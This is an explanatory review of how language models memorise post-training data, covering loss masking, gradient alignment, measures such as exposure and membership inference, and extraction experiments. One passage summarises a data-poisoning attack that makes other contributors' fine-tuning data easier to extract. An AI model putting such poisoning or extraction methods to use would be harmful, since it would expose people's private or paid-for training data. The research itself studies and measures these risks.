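# Memorisation under reinforcement learning and supervised instruction tuning: equal compute, masked prompts and the leakage of alignment data

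## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers build them in two broad phases. They pretrain the network on a very large body of text, then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests or solves mathematics problems more reliably. A model has memorised a piece of its training data when it can reproduce it beyond what general skill with language would allow. Most research on memorisation has dealt with pretraining data, where the worries are private information and copyrighted text. Post-training data adds a commercial worry, because companies pay people to write and rate much of it.

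Reinforcement learning, one family of post-training methods, has a reputation for memorising less than supervised training does. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) summarises this view in Appendix A.2, a review of earlier work. The paper uses "alignment data" to mean any data chosen to steer a model's behaviour or skills, from safety examples to mathematics problems. The appendix starts from the finding that models remember late training data better than early data, so they should remember post-training data well because it comes last. It then gives two reasons why they might not. Developers regularly leave prompt tokens out of the training loss, so the model is not trained to predict them. The appendix also reports that earlier work had found reinforcement learning "less likely to memorize than standard instruction tuning (with the same compute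 budget)".

Barbero and colleagues present this as one side of an open question. Their own experiments lean the other way, since the models they tested repeated data from both supervised and reinforcement learning stages. For the second reason they cite *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that complete programmers' code. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes research on memorisation through reinforcement learning as limited, and the only experiments it discusses under that heading are those of Pappu and colleagues.

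The starting point, that models retain data seen late in training, has firmer support. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, planted random strings in the training data of a small language model and tracked how easily an attacker could pick them out afterwards. Within 10,000 further training steps, the attacker did no better than chance. Strings that occurred many times were easier to pick out at first and took longer to be forgotten. In an image model, examples seen just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step) stayed memorised for longer than examples seen just after it. Recency is therefore one of several influences, and these experiments did not involve masked prompts or reinforcement learning.

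The claim is easy to confuse with the similar slogan in the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Chu and colleagues trained a model on a card game in which it must combine four cards to reach 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell from 11.5% to 3.4% with supervised training. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but their test measures accuracy after a change of rules. A model could fail it without being able to recite a single training example. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also dispute the slogan in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, finding that supervised training generalises as well as reinforcement learning once the two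 have the same total budget of sampled responses. Neither result directly shows how much training text a model can reproduce.

### Post-training in outline

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), "lamb" should get a high probability after "Mary had a little", and "the" a low one. The loss measures how far the prediction missed. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits. The gradient has one number for each of the model's weights and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a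 small step in the opposite direction for each batch of examples, and these steps are the only way the model can retain anything from its data.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts, such as questions, each paired with a reference response. Training raises the probability of the response given the prompt. SFT on instruction data is called instruction tuning. Developers usually apply loss masking, which gives the prompt tokens zero weight in the loss. The model still conditions its predictions on the prompt, but the loss does not train it to predict the prompt itself.

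In reinforcement learning, the model writes the response by sampling, and this response is called a rollout. A scoring procedure grades the rollout, and the training step makes it more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. The difference between the actual and expected scores is called the advantage.

The two main variants differ in where the score comes from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages, which Pappu and colleagues describe for code completion. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of the task. They then train a second network, the reward model, on human judgements of good and bad responses, until it can score new responses the way people would. Finally, the fine-tuned model writes rollouts and the reward model scores them. This last stage uses only the prompts and discards any reference responses.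 It also includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and it keeps the model from exploiting quirks of the reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a rule or a program. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer in the rollout with the known one. The training set holds questions and answers but no worked reasoning, because the model produces the reasoning during training. Some RLVR recipes drop the KL penalty to let the model explore more freely.

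Direct preference learning falls between these methods and SFT. It trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model or rollouts. Developers often use several methods in sequence. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open OLMo 2 models with SFT on about 939,000 examples, then direct preference learning on 378,000 and RLVR on 29,900. Comparing "reinforcement learning" with "instruction tuning" in such a model therefore partly means comparing datasets of very different sizes.

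Chat models receive their input in a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark, for example, where the user's and assistant's turns begin. These tokens usually first appear in post-training, so they occur only alongside post-training data in what the model is trained on. Barbero and colleagues use them as a cue to extract that data.

### Ways to measure memorisation

The simplest test splits a training example in two and gives the model the first part. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts the second part as extractable if the model then produces it exactly under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the prompt "My phone number is" yields "555-6789", the number is extractable. The result depends heavily on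 how much of the preceding text the tester has. With the paper's largest model, 33% of the sampled sequences were extractable with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. These percentages don't apply to the training data as a whole, because the sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in it. A failed extraction is weak evidence that the model retained nothing, since a longer prompt might have succeeded.

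A successful extraction can also mislead if the text is short or easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on matched passages written after its training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The false-positive level, calibrated on the later passages, was 1.84%, about a quarter of that. With 50-token continuations, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. Length matters for post-training data because the reference answer in an RLVR dataset may be a single number, which is far too short for an exact match to prove memorisation.

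Exact matching also misses near copies. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, showed that defences against verbatim copying still let approximate copies through. One of their two measures is based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer string gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. Pappu and colleagues count a normalised distance of 0.1 or below as a match. If the model writes "555-6780" for "555-6789", one character in eight is wrong, so the distance is 0.125 and the output is not a match. Over the whole sentence, the same error is one character in 27, which gives a distance of 0.04 and counts as a match. Some researchers instead report similarity, which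 is one minus the distance, so the equivalent cut-off is 0.9.

A match does not show whether a model memorised the text or could have produced it anyway. Given the code fragment `range(10`, any competent model will close the bracket, whether or not that line was in its training data. Tests of counterfactual memorisation therefore compare models trained on an example with models that were not. The original score, defined in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), is the difference in average accuracy between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and measured the share of tokens that each model predicted correctly. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-options notice, one of many built on the same template, scored under 0.04, because models that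 were not trained on it had been trained on others like it. Pappu and colleagues use a yes-or-no version that takes less compute, in which an example counts if the trained model reproduces its target within the 0.1 cut-off and a single control model, trained without any of the test data, does not. The method can miss memorised text when a dataset holds many near-copies of a problem, because removing one of them changes little and the score comes out low.

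The exposure score, from *The Secret Sharer*, works on planted secrets. The tester invents a secret at random from a known set of candidates, inserts it in the training data, and afterwards ranks all the candidates by how probable the model finds them. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. A code that ranks first has the maximum exposure, 13.29 bits. At rank 100 it has 6.64 bits, and at rank 5,000, about the rank expected by chance, it has 1 bit. Each bit lost doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a speech recognition experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 bits in the 10,000 steps after the secrets left the training data, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. Even a secret with high exposure may not appear in the model's output. Carlini and colleagues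 planted a nine-digit number that ranked first among a billion candidates, but greedy decoding from the opening words would have missed it, because its first digit was 2 and the model's most probable digit at that point was 0.

In membership inference, an attacker holds a candidate text and tries to decide whether it was in the training set. The model need not output the text. The attacker typically uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on texts it has trained on. Researchers report success as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen training text as likelier to be a member than a randomly chosen outside text. If two training texts have losses of 1.0 and 2.0, and two outside texts have losses of 1.5 and 3.0, the training text has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC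 is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known attacks, and its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary pretraining conditions. They also found no correlation between an example's vulnerability to this attack and its extractability, so measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other.

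The last measure, semantic match, compares meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and the score is the similarity of two lists. Barbero and colleagues count a generated text as memorised when its best match in the training data scores at least 0.95, a cut-off they chose by inspecting examples.

In one of their examples, two measures disagree about whether a model memorised its training data. An OLMo 2 model generated a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The post-training data contains the same question with the same correct option, 5184, and nearly the same working. The four wrong options and some of the connecting words differ. The embedding similarity is 0.986, above the 0.95 cut-off for memorisation, but the edit similarity is 0.699, below its cut-off of 0.9.

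Whether edit distance or semantic match is the better measure depends on what is at stake. A competitor who wants training material loses nothing if a question's wrong options change, but a few changed digits would make a credit card number worthless, so edit distance would be the right measure there. Semantic match also lacks the comparison that counterfactual memorisation makes with a model that never trained on the text. Another of Barbero and colleagues' matches, at 0.95, is a school problem about how tall a girl named Emily is after growing some inches, with a brother in one version and a sister in the other. A model that had never trained on that problem might well write something close to it. Pappu and colleagues found low rates with a strict edit-distance test and a control model, while Barbero and colleagues found high ones with semantic matching and no control, so both results could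 be right.

### Prompts, responses and preferences

"Memorising the data" can refer to at least three different things, and the methods treat them differently.

| Data | SFT with masked prompts | RLHF, final stage | RLVR | Direct preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Input only | Input only | Input only | Input only |
| Reference response | Training target | Not in use | Known answer goes to the checker | No separate reference |
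| Preference data | None | Reaches the model only through the reward model's scores | None | Training target |

SFT and reinforcement learning differ most in how they use the reference response. SFT trains the model to reproduce that exact text. The model never receives it in the final stage of RLHF, and in RLVR the known answer affects training only through the checker's result for a rollout. If a study finds that models memorise reference responses under SFT but not under reinforcement learning, much of the difference arises because only SFT trains the model directly on that text.

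In RLHF, the reward model trains on the preference data and may memorise it, but the language model receives only a score for each rollout. Direct preference learning puts the responses themselves into the language model's loss. A language model that "learns from preferences" may therefore train directly on the preference data or have hardly any exposure to it.

Masked SFT and reinforcement learning both leave the prompt out of the loss, since reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes. Both still feed the prompt to the model at every step. Masking might lower recall of prompts compared with SFT that trains on every token, but it cannot by itself explain why reinforcement learning would memorise less than masked SFT. The two reasons listed in the appendix may largely be the same reason where prompts are concerned, so their effects may not add up.

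The phrase "with the same compute budget" also needs care. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Reinforcement learning uses some of its compute to generate rollouts, so two methods given the same compute may differ in how much data they use, how often they repeat each example and how skilled the final model is. Repetition alone can change the result. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice over half a dataset instead of once over all of it, with the same total number of tokens, the AUROC of their attack rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

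The claim therefore comes apart into questions that need separate evidence:

- Does leaving the prompt out of the loss keep its wording out of the weights, or can the wording get in through the loss on the response?
- When prompts are masked on both sides, does reinforcement learning still leave less recall than SFT, and of which data: prompts, reference responses or preferences?
- Did the study behind the claim hold compute equal, and would the result survive if data or repetitions were equal instead?
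- How much post-training data can someone recover from a finished model, and how much of that would a model that never trained on it have produced anyway?

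## What leaving prompt tokens out of the loss does to the gradient

A loss mask can keep a prompt's wording out of the weights only if it removes every part of the gradient that could put it there. To see which parts it removes, join a prompt Q and its response A into one text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and give each token a weight mₜ of 0 or 1. The SFT loss is then

loss = −(1/N) × Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

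where the sum runs over all the tokens and N is a scaling number that becomes important further on. With every weight at 1, this is the loss of ordinary pretraining. Loss masking sets the weights of the prompt tokens to 0. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open datasets, applies the same rule to conversations: the user's messages get 0 and the assistant's replies get 1.

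The probability of the whole text is the probability of the prompt Q times the probability of the response A given the prompt. Without a mask, the sum of log-probabilities is therefore log P(Q) + log P(A|Q), and the mask removes log P(Q). If the prompt is "Capital of Peru?" and the response is "Lima", masked training penalises the model only for giving "Lima" a low probability after the whole question, while unmasked training also penalises it for giving "Peru" a low probability after "Capital of". According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, a target that the loss ignores adds nothing to the gradient.

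### What the response sends back through the prompt

Most current language models are transformers. In each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. An attention step in each layer lets this computation draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the prediction of "Lima" depends on what the model computed at "Peru". When training corrects that prediction, the gradient flows back through attention and also changes how the model processes "Peru".

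Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by imagining that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j, then

total gradient = Σⱼ Σᵢ≤ⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

because a prediction can depend only on its own position and earlier ones. Take a three-token prompt and a two-token response. The model makes four predictions, one at each token except the last, which gives ten terms. The mask removes the losses at the first two positions and, with them, three terms. Of the seven that remain, six run through computations at prompt positions. The count says nothing about how large the terms are, but it shows how little of the prompt's processing a mask puts out of training's reach.

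*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the gradient more finely, by its route relative to one chosen hidden state. The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions and arrives through attention. The shared part bypasses the chosen hidden state but still affects it, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Masking removes the direct part at every prompt position except the last, where the next token is the first token of the response. The pre-cached and shared parts lose only what the losses on prompt tokens contributed.

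The gradient that still reaches masked prompt tokens through attention, from losses on later tokens, can teach a model a good deal. In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the first half of each text is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first. Recording that the previous token was "A" does not help to predict the random half, so the gradient that teaches the model to record it there comes from losses in the second half, much as it would with a masked prompt. Small transformers learned the task under ordinary training but failed when the gradient through attention was blocked. Wu and colleagues found a similarly sharp gap on a synthetic arithmetic task. On ordinary text, however, blocking these gradients did little harm to a small GPT-2-type model. The harm grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

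These gradients train the hidden states at prompt positions to hold whatever makes the response easier to predict, but they don't directly train the model to write the prompt. A model could therefore learn to recognise a particular training question and link it to its response without being able to produce the question. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes each token as having two roles, as a target to predict and as context for later predictions. Masking a token's loss removes only the first role. The method in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) masks the loss on risky passages in pretraining data so that the model can learn to respond to such text without learning to generate it.

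A masked prompt's wording becomes recoverable only if the weight changes that make the response more probable also make the prompt's tokens more probable. This may happen, because the model uses the same weights to predict both.

### When training on the response makes the prompt more likely

Barbero and colleagues work out the condition in an appendix entitled "Accidental gradient alignment". They had observed verbatim recall of training data even where the loss masked it, and wrote the appendix to understand how that could happen.

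Let g_A be the gradient of log P(A|Q) and g_Q the gradient of log P(Q), so that each points in the direction that raises its own log-probability fastest. A masked training step with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to

θ′ = θ + η g_A

For a small step, the change in any quantity is approximately the inner product of the step and that quantity's gradient. (The inner product of two lists multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.) Applied to the prompt, this gives

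change in log P(Q) ≈ η (g_A · g_Q)

If the inner product is positive, training on the response makes the prompt more probable, although the prompt contributed nothing to the loss. Without the mask, and with the same scaling, the step is η (g_A + g_Q), so that

change in log P(Q) ≈ η (g_A · g_Q) + η |g_Q|²

The additional term is η times the squared length of the prompt gradient, which is never negative. Masking the prompt removes this term, which can only raise the prompt's probability, and leaves one that can raise or lower it.

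A model with only two weights is enough to show this. Let the prompt gradient be (3, 0) and the learning rate 0.01, and consider two possible response gradients:

| Change in log P(Q) | Response gradient (1, 2) | Response gradient (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt masked | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Prompt not masked | +0.12 | +0.06 |

With natural logarithms, a change of 0.03 multiplies the prompt's probability by about 1.03, and a change of 0.12 multiplies it by about 1.13. If the gradients stayed the same from step to step, which they do not, making the prompt a million times more probable would take about 460 masked steps or 115 unmasked ones. The mask slows memorisation of the prompt to a quarter of its unmasked speed in this example, but with the other response gradient, masked training makes the prompt less probable.

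Whether the inner product is usually positive or negative has to be measured. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) compared the average log-probability per token of training prompts before and after response-only tuning. It fell in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, as it would if the inner product were mostly negative. But the average can fall even if a few prompts become much more probable, and those are the ones an attacker would recover.

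Barbero and colleagues call their derivation "mathematical speculation", and it shows only that a leak is possible. They also caution that the likelihood of one exact question may be the wrong measure, because a model may have learned the question's template and fill it with other numbers. Measuring this would require summing the probabilities of all reasonable variants, which quickly becomes intractable.

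The derivation also ignores the rest of the batch. A real step averages the gradients of many responses, and any of them can raise or lower the probability of a given prompt. Training on a response that explains a polynomial division, for example, probably makes text about polynomials more probable in general, including both the example's own prompt and polynomial questions that appear nowhere in the dataset. A positive inner product is then a sign of learning the subject. The gain in probability counts as memorisation in the counterfactual sense only if it is larger for the example's own prompt than for comparable prompts outside the training set.

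Developers mostly train with Adam, which can change the effect on the prompt because it rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. If the response gradient is (−1, 4) and the prompt gradient is (3, 1), their inner product is +1, and a small step along the response gradient makes the prompt more probable. If Adam evens out the two entries of the step to (−1, 1), the inner product with the prompt gradient becomes −2, and the prompt becomes less probable. The first-order approximation also describes only one small step. Both gradients change over thousands of steps, so a direction that made a prompt more probable early in training may make it less probable later.

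The same inner product matters in reinforcement learning, where a rollout takes the place of the written response and the advantage scales the step.

### How the mask shifts weight to the response

Masking the prompt also changes the scaling number N in the loss, which can increase the weight of each response token. Training software commonly averages the loss, and PyTorch takes that average over the tokens it does not ignore. For a 100-token prompt with a 20-token response, masking the prompt reduces N from 120 to 20 and raises the weight of each response token from 1/120 to 1/20. Developers might adopt the mask partly to limit memorisation, but it makes each response token in this example count six times as much. In a batch of many examples, the factor is the total number of tokens divided by the number of response tokens.

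Not every training set-up does this. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, reports switching from the average to a plain sum, under which a response token has the same weight whether or not the prompt is masked. The recipe switched because common software averages the loss incorrectly when it processes a batch in pieces. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this fault in several training libraries, which average within each piece and then average the results, as if all pieces held the same number of response tokens. If one piece has 20 response tokens and another has 180, each token should have a weight of 1/200. The faulty calculation gives 1/40 to tokens in the small piece and 1/360 to those in the large one. Short responses may therefore get far more weight than the developer intended, and if weight drives memorisation,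 they are also most at risk of being memorised.

Adam rescales its steps, so multiplying the whole loss by six changes them very little. Masking still changes which tokens the steps fit. In the example, 100 of the 120 terms pull the weights towards fitting the prompt before masking, whereas afterwards every term pulls them towards fitting the response. This is true whether the loss is a sum or an average, so switching to a sum would not necessarily undo the effect.

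*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained on seven instruction datasets with the loss on responses only and with the loss on prompts as well. Each model was given its training prompts, and its outputs were compared with the training responses using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in short word sequences. As expected, response-only training gave higher overlap on all seven datasets. The gap ranged from 0.85 points on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples (18.15 against 17.30), to 7.02 points on a set with long prompts and short responses (60.96 against 53.94). On LIMA, response-only training also gave a lower loss on the training responses (1.37 against 1.45) but a higher loss on responses from another dataset (1.32 against 1.17).

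*Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) varied the weight on prompt tokens between 0 and 1. Some commercial services have offered such weights, and OpenAI's default was 0.01 until it removed the setting in January 2024. On a dataset with prompts of about 179 tokens and responses of about 15, BLEU overlap with the training responses stayed near 80 for prompt weights from 0 to about 0.1, and fell at higher weights. At 0.1, an average prompt already carries slightly more total weight than its response (17.9 against 14.6), so recall of the responses began to drop only once the prompts carried more than half of the weight in the loss.

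Neither experiment isolates the effect of the change in weighting. Training on prompts also gives the model more varied text to fit, which could reduce overfitting by itself, and both papers favour an explanation of that kind. BLEU overlap is also a looser test of memorisation than verbatim extraction. The results do show that masking prompts can leave a model's outputs closer to its training responses.

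### Why exact recall needs every token

A model reproduces a passage word for word only if it gets every token right. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a pretraining method. Its goldfish loss leaves out a fraction of the tokens, scattered through the text, so the model is trained to predict the tokens around them but never the omitted tokens themselves.

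In their illustration, a model that has memorised a passage gives each next token a probability of 0.999, so it reproduces 16 tokens with probability 0.999¹⁶, or 98.41%. If the loss masked a third of the tokens, and the model can guess each of those from general knowledge with probability 0.95, the chance of reproducing all 16 falls to 75.26%. The gap widens with length. For 256 tokens, the chance is 77.40% without masking and 1.06% with it.

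Hans and colleagues tested the method under conditions meant to force memorisation, training a 7-billion-parameter model 100 times on each of 100 Wikipedia articles. The model could reproduce 84 of the articles verbatim when trained with the standard loss, but none when about a quarter of the tokens were masked. In a separate experiment, they trained a smaller model 50 times on each of 2,000 articles, with the same share of tokens masked. In 81.4% of its attempted continuations of these articles, the first error was at a masked token.

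Prompt masking goes further by leaving no trained tokens in the prompt. If the model predicts each token correctly with probability 0.95, it produces a 16-token prompt 44% of the time and a 256-token prompt about twice in a million attempts. Because these probabilities multiply, a small gain per token can make a long prompt recoverable. If training on responses raised the probability of each prompt token from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of producing the 256-token prompt would rise to 7.6%.

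A mask mainly protects against exact copying. In the 100-article test, the goldfish-trained model still reproduced word sequences from the articles, with gaps, about twice as long as those from a model never trained on them. Membership inference also worked on goldfish-trained models, with slightly lower accuracy.

### Text masked in one place and trained on in another

A passage stays out of the loss only if the mask covers every copy of it. The same news article may appear on many websites with different headers and advertisements, and if each copy were masked in different places, the model would eventually train on every word. Hans and colleagues therefore let the preceding words determine which tokens to mask, so that a repeated passage is always masked in the same places. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which applies masking to private data, notes that two methods can mask the same share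 of sensitive tokens and still differ in extraction risk if one of them never masks a particular private value.

Prompt masking doesn't reliably keep a user's text out of the loss, because it weights tokens by speaker, regardless of content. The same sentence has a weight of 0 in a user's message and 1 in an assistant's reply. If a user pastes in an email and asks for better punctuation, the reply repeats nearly all of the email, and the repeated text counts towards the loss.

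How much the model retains from such a quotation depends on how hard the quotation was to predict. When the original is a few lines earlier, a capable model can copy it and may give each token a probability of 0.99. A token's gradient at the output layer is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so each copied token contributes about a fiftieth as much as one predicted at 0.5. Quoting within the same conversation therefore exposes the text to training, but perhaps only weakly.

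A question's exposure is much greater when it appears in a response and the model has nothing to copy it from. Some training examples ask the model to write questions. In one that Barbero and colleagues print, the prompt supplies the answer, "Sentence A", and asks for a question that would justify it. The response asks which of two sentences is against common sense, one saying that a man used petrol to put out a fire and the other that he used water. An OLMo 2 model later generated a close variant of this question, with a semantic match of 0.97. The source of that output was a response with full weight in the loss, although the output looks like a leaked prompt.

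Huerta-Enochian and Ko created such examples on a large scale with a technique they call prompt inversion. They reversed ordinary pairs, such as a question about who is president of South Korea and an assistant's reply, so that the model received the reply and had to predict the question. If a dataset contained both versions of a pair, the model would be trained on the question in the reversed version even though it was masked in the original.

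Long conversations offer more chances for this. *How Far Can Camels Go?* trains on every assistant turn and masks every user turn. If the assistant drafts a letter and the user pastes it back with a request for changes, the mask covers only the pasted copy, and the model still trains on the original. If the assistant later summarises what the user wrote, the loss includes some of the user's wording.

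The second copy may also be outside the post-training data. Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly include alignment data in earlier stages of training, where the loss normally covers every token. Before concluding that the model learned a recovered prompt from its masked copy, a tester would have to search the responses and the earlier training data for the same text.

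## Experiments on recall from masked prompts

Training on a response can, in principle, make its masked prompt more probable. Researchers can test whether prompts leak in practice by training two copies of a model on the same data, one with the loss on all tokens and one with the loss on responses only, and then trying to extract the prompts from both. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran this test in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* on the chat models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using OpenMathInstruct-2 and AceReason, two datasets of mathematics and programming problems.

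Furukawa and Oprea trained each model for three passes over about 5,000 problems with solutions. They then asked it for questions on roughly 400 topics, such as matrices in linear algebra, and sampled an average of 100 responses per topic. The extraction rate is the share of training problems matched by at least one response. A near-verbatim match needs an edit similarity above 0.80 on OpenMathInstruct-2 or 0.75 on AceReason, and a semantic match needs an embedding similarity above 0.85. Pappu and colleagues and Barbero and colleagues use stricter cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. Furukawa and Oprea also gave each model the same requests before tuning, to see how many problems it would match without it.

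| Model and dataset | Type of match | Before tuning | Loss on all tokens | Loss on responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Near-verbatim | 0.51% | 1.84% | 1.19% |
| Llama, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Near-verbatim | 0.36% | 2.31% | 0.93% |
| Qwen, AceReason | Near-verbatim | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.61% |
| Llama, AceReason | Near-verbatim | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.61% |
| Qwen, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Semantic | 1.28% | 2.73% | 1.80% |
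| Llama, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Semantic | 0.24% | 4.15% | 1.21% |
| Qwen, AceReason | Semantic | 0.55% | 2.33% | 1.03% |
| Llama, AceReason | Semantic | 0.00% | 3.79% | 1.88% |

Masking lowered the extraction rate in all eight comparisons, but never to the level of the untuned model. The fair measure of its effect is the share of the increase over the untuned model that it removed, which ranged from about half to three-quarters. For Qwen on OpenMathInstruct-2, tuning on all tokens added 1.33 percentage points to the near-verbatim extraction rate and tuning on responses only added 0.68, so masking removed about half the increase. For Llama on the same dataset, it removed 71%.

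The apparent recall that remains after masking need not be memory of the prompts. A model trained on thousands of solutions learns what kind of problem they solve, so it may write problems that resemble the training set more closely than the untuned model's do. A model tuned on other problems from the same dataset would be a better control for this than an untuned one. Responses can also repeat parts of the prompt. For example, some AceReason prompts supply the first line of a function and ask for code that begins with it, so the loss on a correct response includes that line.

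The main subject of the paper is poisoning, in which an attacker contributes a small share of the training data to make other people's problems easier to extract. With the loss on all tokens, poisoning raised near-verbatim extraction from Llama on AceReason from 1.90% to 6.07%. With masked prompts, the rate on the same dataset rose only from 0.61% to 0.77% for Llama and fell from 0.61% to 0.38% for Qwen. The attack should not lower extraction, so differences of about 0.2 points may be mostly noise. Semantic extraction from the models trained with masked prompts rose in all four cases, by between 0.25 and 1.14 points.

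All these rates depend on how many answers the attacker samples. For a poisoned Qwen model trained with the loss on all tokens, sampling ten times as many answers raised near-verbatim extraction from 6.48% to 19.31%. The masked rates would presumably rise with more samples too, so comparing the columns is more informative than any single rate.

The kind of text can affect memorisation much more than masking does. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model for one pass on a million short sequences from each of six sources. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The rate was 0.015% for general web text, 4.09% for chat logs and 4.59% for company emails, a 300-fold range. They attribute much of the memorisation of chats and emails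 to duplicates and templates. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiment, by comparison, masking changed the extraction rate by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5.

### Names that appear only in the input

Private information in prompts is a harder case to judge. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied personal data that appears in a fine-tuning dataset's inputs but not in its target outputs. Their largest real-world dataset contains 26,306 German hospital discharge letters, from which the model writes each patient's follow-up plan. Szep and colleagues replaced names in the plans with placeholders, so patients' and doctors' names remain only in the letters.

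The memorisation test gave the model the 50 tokens before a name in a training letter and checked whether greedy decoding continued with that name. It almost never extracted a name from small models. A stronger version also gave the first letter of the name. With this version, the number of names extracted from Llama 3.2 1B rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 afterwards, while the number for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83 to 48. Among the seven models tested, the count rose in the four smallest and fell in the three largest.

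The rise to 91 hits comes from one unusual run. Szep and colleagues trained the 1B model five times with different random seeds, and the other four runs gave between 29 and 36 hits. The unusual run produced only 15 distinct names, the same number as the untuned model. Its additional hits were repeats of a few names and don't show that fine-tuning exposed more people.

The letters were private and stayed inside the hospital's systems, so the untuned models' hits were presumably guesses, helped by the first letter and perhaps by an earlier mention of the name in the same passage. Fine-tuning changes how a model guesses as well as what it remembers. On the ordinary probe, the 1B model's correct postcodes fell from 775 to 30 after fine-tuning, and Szep and colleagues suggest that tuning had suppressed generic guesses. A count taken after tuning reflects changes in both memory and guessing, so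 neither 91 nor 48 is a count of memorised names.

Szep and colleagues also report that the number of times a name occurs in the training letters explains less than 24% of the variance in how often the 1B model produced it. They conclude that repetition is a poor predictor of this kind of memorisation. But they count any generated name that occurs anywhere in the dataset, even if it doesn't belong in the letter under test. The run they plotted produced 6,995 such names, fewer than the 9,638 from the untuned model. If most of these are guesses at common names, the weak relationship is poor evidence of how repetition affects memory.

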